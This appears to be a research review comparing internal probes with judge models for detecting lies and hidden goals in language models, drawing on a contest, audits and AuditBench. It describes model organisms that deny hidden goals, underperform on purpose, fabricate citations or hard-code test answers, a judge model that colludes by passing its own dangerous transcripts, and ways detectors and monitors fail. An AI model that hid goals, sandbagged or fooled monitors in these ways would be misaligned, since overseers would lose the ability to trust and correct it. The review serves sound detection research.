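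The most capable judges may not have had a fair test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones from Qwen3.5-397B, mostly because a cybersecurity filter blocked the request. The researchers scored each refusal as maximum suspicion, so no threshold could keep its false positives to 1%. Without the filter, it might have beaten the probes.

The judges and the probes also had different information:

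| Information | Judge | Probe on Qwen3.5 or Nemotron-3 | Probe on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task, agent's messages, tool calls and earlier results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt with the hidden task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's reasoning | No | No | Yes |

The probes read only the final question and answer, but the hidden states there also depend on the system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the benchmark's regular reminders of the hidden task, partly because leaving them in the transcript would make detection nearly trivial, but the original instruction remained in the context.

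Recognizing that instruction isn't enough to explain the results. In Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs, 5,875 of the 16,896 negative steps came from runs with a hidden task, before the agent had started on it. A detector that flagged every step with such an instruction would have an AUROC of:

(11,021 + ½ × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83

It would also flag 35% of the negative steps. The probes did far better, so they must respond to what the agent has done. But they could still benefit from comparing its actions with the instruction, which the judges could not do. A judge with the system prompt would be a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

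Access to reasoning probably matters less. Keeping the reasoning in the context changed the probes' AUROC on SHADE-Arena by less than 0.02 for Nemotron-3 Ultra, and made the probes worse for the two smaller Nemotron models. The researchers did not test removing the reasoning from Kimi K3's agent transcripts.

Probes also have advantages that recall doesn't measure. They need far less computation than a judge that rereads the transcript at every step. They also can't collude with the agent, as a judge model could. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model trained to rate transcripts accurately, except for certain dangerous ones of its own, which it always passed. However, probes work well only when the agent is a capable model. At a 1% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the best probe caught 14% of positive steps for Qwen3.5-2B, compared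 with 73% to 75% for the Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion or more parameters.

### The same denial from two models

Hidden goals learned in training avoid the system prompt problem, because no instruction states the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that deny having the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training distribution, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Someone reading only the text would have to guess, for the reasons given in the discussion of theory.

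One weakness of this comparison is that the hidden states come from two different models, which might differ in ways unrelated to lying. A test within a single model helps to rule this out. The researchers trained a model to promote Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt labels the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. The two prompts differ only in this label, and neither mentions the goal.

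When asked about the goal, the organism denies it in both the enterprise and free-tier cases. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials of other goals, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier denials. But the free-tier denials still tended to score higher than the honest denials of other goals (AUROC 0.75), so the probe may also respond to the topic or to a trace of the inactive goal.

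The case for internal access is weaker across all eight of the study's organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. For each organism, the detectors had to distinguish false denials of its own goal from honest denials of goals it lacked. The table also includes an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

| Hidden behaviour | Self-report | Axial probe | Activation oracle |
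|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Promotes itself | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

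The axial probe beat self-report on four organisms and lost on the other four. The oracle matched or beat self-report on all eight, but by no more than 0.08, and it needs much more computation than a probe. An outsider who can ask a follow-up question and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" therefore gets most of the benefit of access to the weights. An interface that returns only text would not provide these probabilities directly.

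Two more tests involve lies that can't be confirmed from the transcript alone. In the first, a model that always gives one answer to a multiple-choice question receives a hint that a different answer is correct. If it switches without mentioning the hint, the researchers ask whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and fill in "Yes" as its reply, which is a lie. In one example from Qwen3.5-397B, the contrast score was −0.48 for the lie and −14.81 for an honest "Yes" to the same question. The axial probe and self-report came close to a perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. The probe did better than self-report on three of the smaller or less capable models. A judge that knows the subject could also notice that the model had argued for a wrong answer.

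The second test uses false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, a clear gain over asking the model itself (self-report), which ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a judge from another developer would have done well by design. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a detector could more easily succeed by recognizing the question.

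### Two results for the same organisms

Seven of these organisms are the ones on which Cooney and colleagues' probes did badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the earlier study's best probe, "did you lie?", on the kind of test that study used:

| Organisms | "Did you lie?" probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four based on AuditBench, an earlier collection | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
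| Two that assume the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| One that underperforms at mathematics | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

In this comparison, the axial probe read the denial with the model's reasoning still in the context. The hidden goal appears in that reasoning, because both studies kept only lies where it does. The 0.94 is therefore not evidence that the probe can find a goal the model never writes down. The earlier table, where the researchers removed the reasoning, is better evidence on that question.

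Much of the improvement comes from the new probe's design. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The best of them scored about 0.09 below the axial probe and about 0.11 above the older probe. The 0.11 difference could come from the training data, but the two studies also used different questions and a slightly different mix of models. The researchers picked the best layer using the test results, which inflates its score.

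The studies conflict less at the strict thresholds an auditor would need. With a 2% false positive rate and the reasoning removed, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals, and self-report caught 39%. Because the probe missed more than half of these lies, its result doesn't overturn Cooney and colleagues' earlier conclusion that detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

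Both studies also tested organisms that had not been trained to evade a detector. The Deception Team at FAR.AI expects probes to hold up better than judges under ordinary reinforcement learning, because models depend on their internal representations and can't easily replace them. Cooney and colleagues recommend testing this by training organisms against the detectors.

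## Contests and audits in which teams choose their own methods

In many of the experiments so far, the researchers who proposed a detector also chose the detectors it was compared with, so a badly prompted judge or a weak probe could decide the result. Contests reduce this problem because every team benefits from using the strongest signals it can find. If teams with access to a model's internals still rely mainly on its text, the internals probably added little within the time and data the teams had.

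### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest was a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. The research group Cadenza Labs ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers read the internals of open-weight models remotely. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and average AUROC on held-out test sets would decide the final ranking. As in Liars' Bench, a statement counted as a lie if the model believed it was false.

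The most detailed account of the contest comes from EleutherAI, a research group that led both leaderboards for most of the month. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some had extra training that changed how they lied, such as a version of Gemma that called Somalia a delicious type of pasta.

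In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The white-box track added the suspect's hidden states and token probabilities, so a white-box entry could use the token probabilities without the hidden states. Detectors had 30 minutes to score each dataset of 400 transcripts and no internet access.

Teams could follow their progress on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table averages AUROC over the three model families:

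| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began, so most of the room for improvement was on Notus, where the judge and the probes did little better than guessing. EleutherAI closed most of that gap without reading the suspect's internals. Its black-box detector takes the judge through three steps:

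1. Hide the suspect's final reply and have the judge answer the user's question itself.
2. Show the judge the reply and have it list the factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging.
3. Ask the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive, then ask again with the two options in the opposite order.

The judge had only 9 billion parameters, so most of the improvement came from how the team used it. A published comparison that uses only one simple judge prompt could easily understate how well a judge can detect failures from the text.

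### What the white-box entry added

For the white-box track, EleutherAI kept this detector and added two signals. The first is a self-evaluation in which the suspect model receives its own conversation, presented as another model's, and answers whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" and gives the result the same weight as the judge's score. The second is a linear probe, which the detector uses only when the transcript contains tool calls and the judge has found no factual claim to check.

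Together, the two signals raised the average AUROC by 0.019. On Notus, the change was +0.060 for Qwen, +0.012 for Gemma and −0.018 for Nemotron. EleutherAI found that presenting a model's conversations as someone else's worked very well for Qwen but not for the other two families. So most of the gain on Notus probably came from the self-evaluation, which needs token probabilities but not hidden states.

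Balanced accuracy rose more, from 0.832 to 0.890. Part of this increase seems to come from better thresholds, because balanced accuracy for Nemotron on Notus rose by 0.088 even though the detector became slightly worse at ranking lies.

Other teams also relied heavily on text. In the first week, team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with a black-box detector, ahead of every white-box entry at that point. The organisers later disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed, but its score still suggests that a more capable judge can improve detection considerably. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads hidden states from the trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, so running it on a transcript doesn't require the suspect's weights.

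On the last day, a team called SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. Both leading teams scored only about 0.02 higher with white-box access. EleutherAI later learned that SAIN had used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass over each transcript.

### Results on hidden data

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets, which included both fine-tuned models and models prompted to lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran their own detectors on eight of these datasets and compared them with the 30 published white-box entries:

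| Detector | Mean AUROC | Place among the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.868 | 1 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.784 | 5 |
| Role-play direction | 0.705 | 11 |
| Role-play direction plus knowledge direction | 0.657 | 16 |

The last three rows give hypothetical places because those detectors were not contest entries. The role-play direction is the difference between a model's average hidden state when it plays deceptive characters and its average when it plays honest ones, so it needs no labelled lies. When the researchers kept the suspect's written reasoning in the transcript, this direction scored 0.799, which would have placed third.

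The winning entry, like the strongest part of EleutherAI's white-box additions, scores the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. That judgement can come from the model's text or token probabilities, so the hidden results do not clearly show that the winner's lead came from hidden states.

The results suggest that many teams could have used probes better. A plain logistic regression, trained on statements that follow instructions to be honest or to deceive, would have beaten most of the white-box entries. It scored 0.78 to 0.86 on datasets based on three AuditBench behaviours, but its mean score was still 0.084 below the winner's. On Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game, the best white-box entry scored only 0.61.

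A technical problem may also have held back the white-box teams. Al Zami and colleagues report that it is unclear whether the contest software applied the fine-tuning when teams read the hidden states of the Qwen models. If it did not, those teams were trying to detect lies in a model that had not been fine-tuned to tell them. These results also cover only the white-box track, so they don't show how much the additional access helped on hidden data.

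### Identical replies

EleutherAI tested whether a judge could tell when a model's "I don't know" is a lie, which the reply alone doesn't show. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. After every question, they put the same apology and claim not to know the answer. That claim is false for the first group and true for the second.

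Three judges from different model families reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. When Qwen 3.5 9B was asked whether it knew the answer, without being shown the reply, its response predicted the label about as well. Whether Qwen could actually answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. When questions were matched on whether the judge knew the answer, the judges' ability to separate the two groups was indistinguishable from chance.

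The same effect lets one model's internals predict another model's errors. The test exaggerates the effect somewhat because it leaves out questions that Gemma answered correctly only some of the time. The researchers also supplied the denials, so Gemma never decided to lie. When the denials were about the model itself, no outside fact could help, and the judges did no better than chance. A judge's general knowledge is therefore of little use in detecting a secret goal.

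Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test with hidden states, using the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous knowledge that models falsely deny knowing. To build their knowledge direction, they wrote the same two denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The direction is the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups. They then tested it on lies and honest denials with the same wording:

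| Model | Lies, honest denials | Role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78, 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494, 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435, 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34, 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same. The last column is the AUROC that 97.5% of randomly chosen directions do not exceed. This threshold is well above 0.5, so a result of 0.72 on Llama is weak evidence that a direction detects lies. The knowledge direction exceeds the threshold clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen.

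The knowledge direction's scores are in about the same range as the judges' scores on trivia, but the two tests use different questions. A judge may find it harder to guess whether a suspect knows the answer to a specialist question about hazardous material, and Al Zami and colleagues note that the judge in Liars' Bench failed to detect lies about such questions. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so the knowledge direction may be detecting differences between the questions. Running both detectors on the same questions would show whether the suspect's hidden states add anything to a judge's estimate of what the suspect knows.

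### Probes that reverse on new kinds of lie

EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes during the contest. Many worked on the development data but fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. The team later ran five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one, where it tended to give honest replies higher scores than lies.

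The hazardous-knowledge questions show how a reversal can happen. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that flags every denial, without reading any hidden states, would have an AUROC of:

½ × (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

A detector that instead treats every denial as honest would score 0.084. A probe that has learned something about wording could score near either figure without measuring whether the model is lying.

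Al Zami and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive scored 0.12 on these questions at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40. The layer-40 probe reversed on insider trading, scoring 0.34. A role-play direction built from characters who deny knowledge flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge, but also 95% of the honest denials.

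Even with an AUROC of 0.94, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

### Combining a judge with a probe

The reversals explain why EleutherAI restricted its probe to transcripts with tool calls and no checkable claims. The judge has little evidence in those cases, so a probe is more likely to improve the result and less likely to make it worse. But the rule is specific to the contest's data, and the published scores don't separate the probe's contribution from that of the self-evaluation.

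The team also suggests using several narrow probes to decide how to examine a reply. One probe might detect terse replies, another factual errors, and a third cases where the model changed its answer partway through. A judge could then learn when each signal is informative.

Another option is to run a probe on everything and send only the flagged replies to a judge. Take the earlier example of 100,000 replies that include 100 lies. Suppose the probe has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate on the replies it receives. The numbers at each stage would be:

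| Stage | Replies examined | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100,000 | 95 | 4,995 |
| Judge | 5,090 | about 86 | about 100 |

The judge would read about 5% of the replies, and nearly half of those it flagged would be lies. But this works only if the probe can detect the kind of lie in question. If the probe instead scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies, it discards most of the lies before the judge sees them. Also sending the judge a random sample of the replies the probe didn't flag would help reveal this failure.

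### Lies that a judge can check

The contest probably favoured judges. The development examples that EleutherAI lists are mostly simple factual errors, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 2. The team suspects that most of the contest's datasets also depended on world knowledge. If so, a judge could score well by checking facts.

The definition of a lie also included some easy cases. In one example, a model states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie even though it misleads no one. The definition doesn't cover an agent that misleads its user only through omissions and selective reporting.

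A judge may also struggle when the suspect is more capable or argues persuasively. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that FAR.AI trained to hard-code the expected answer to a programming test, then argue that a general solution was unnecessary. A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted the solution even when its prompt warned about this trick. This shows that such persuasion is possible, but because the judge was weak, it doesn't show how often a strong one would be fooled.

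### AuditBench

An auditor usually has a harder task than a contest team, because the auditor isn't given a suspicious reply to score and has to work out what the model is hiding. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured which tools help with this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

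Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. They trained half on example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the rest with a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, set system prompts and use one additional tool or set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. Selected results were:

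| Tools in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The helper model writes many varied prompts for a tool and runs them all. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a certain behaviour. The other white-box tools were steering towards confessions, activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. Sparse autoencoders break hidden states down into features that people can often name, and the logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden states into predictions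 of the next token.

Hollinsworth and colleagues summarize the study as a failure of white-box methods to improve the agent's results. That is right on average but hides large differences between models:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 either way |
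| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 |

Each group contains 14 models, so the average effect of the white-box tools is within half a point of zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor result. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The published averages imply that the other four white-box tools raised the success rate by about 3 points overall. The three best black-box tools raised it by 16 to 22 points.

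In one case, white-box tools clearly improved on chat alone. The audited model had been trained on documents to criticize AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools with a helper model each succeeded in 15.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the model wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic. These led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

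Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool may provide useful evidence but the agent ignores it, can't separate it from noise or fails to turn it into the right guess. One model, for example, cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The gap also affected black-box tools. When agents could use plain text completion, they didn't use it at all in two thirds of the audits.

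The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of access to internals. The three black-box tools improved results only when a helper model wrote varied prompts, while the sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens read hidden states from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The comparison didn't include a white-box tool with prompts from a helper model. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of noisy internal evidence.

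None of the tools was a trained lie detector. The probe that scored 0.78 to 0.86 on the contest datasets based on AuditBench behaviours had the easier task of detecting whether a particular reply was a lie. An auditor could use such a probe to test a suspicion, but would first need to think of the right question to ask.

### Audits in which internals helped

Some earlier audits give more support for the value of internal access. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Three found it, and *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* notes that the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, though, because teams also differ in skill and luck.

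In a second exercise, auditors with black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. This shows a limit of their methods, but not that using hidden states would have worked.

More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe. A language-model agent that compared a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. The method requires both versions of the model. It may also work better on narrowly trained models, whose hidden states change in simple ways, than on a fault that arose gradually during a developer's normal training.

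Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), teams audited models for undesired behaviour. The methods that worked on language models required hints about the kind of input that triggered the behaviour. Teams could then use those hints in standard black-box and open-weight methods.

### Reports from deployed models

There is little public evidence on how well probes detect errors or deception in deployed models. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention production systems that use probes when discussing probe design, but don't offer them as evidence of how many lies or errors the systems catch. They describe the leading methods for monitoring agents as black-box, including text classifiers and models that review an agent's actions and reasoning.

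Developers may have better evidence than they publish. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* asks them to share internal results on how well monitoring works at scale, and to say whether speed, accuracy or the false positive rate matters most for their use. The most useful report would compare a probe's and a judge's recall and false positive rate on the same sample of real traffic, with people checking some of the replies that neither detector flagged.
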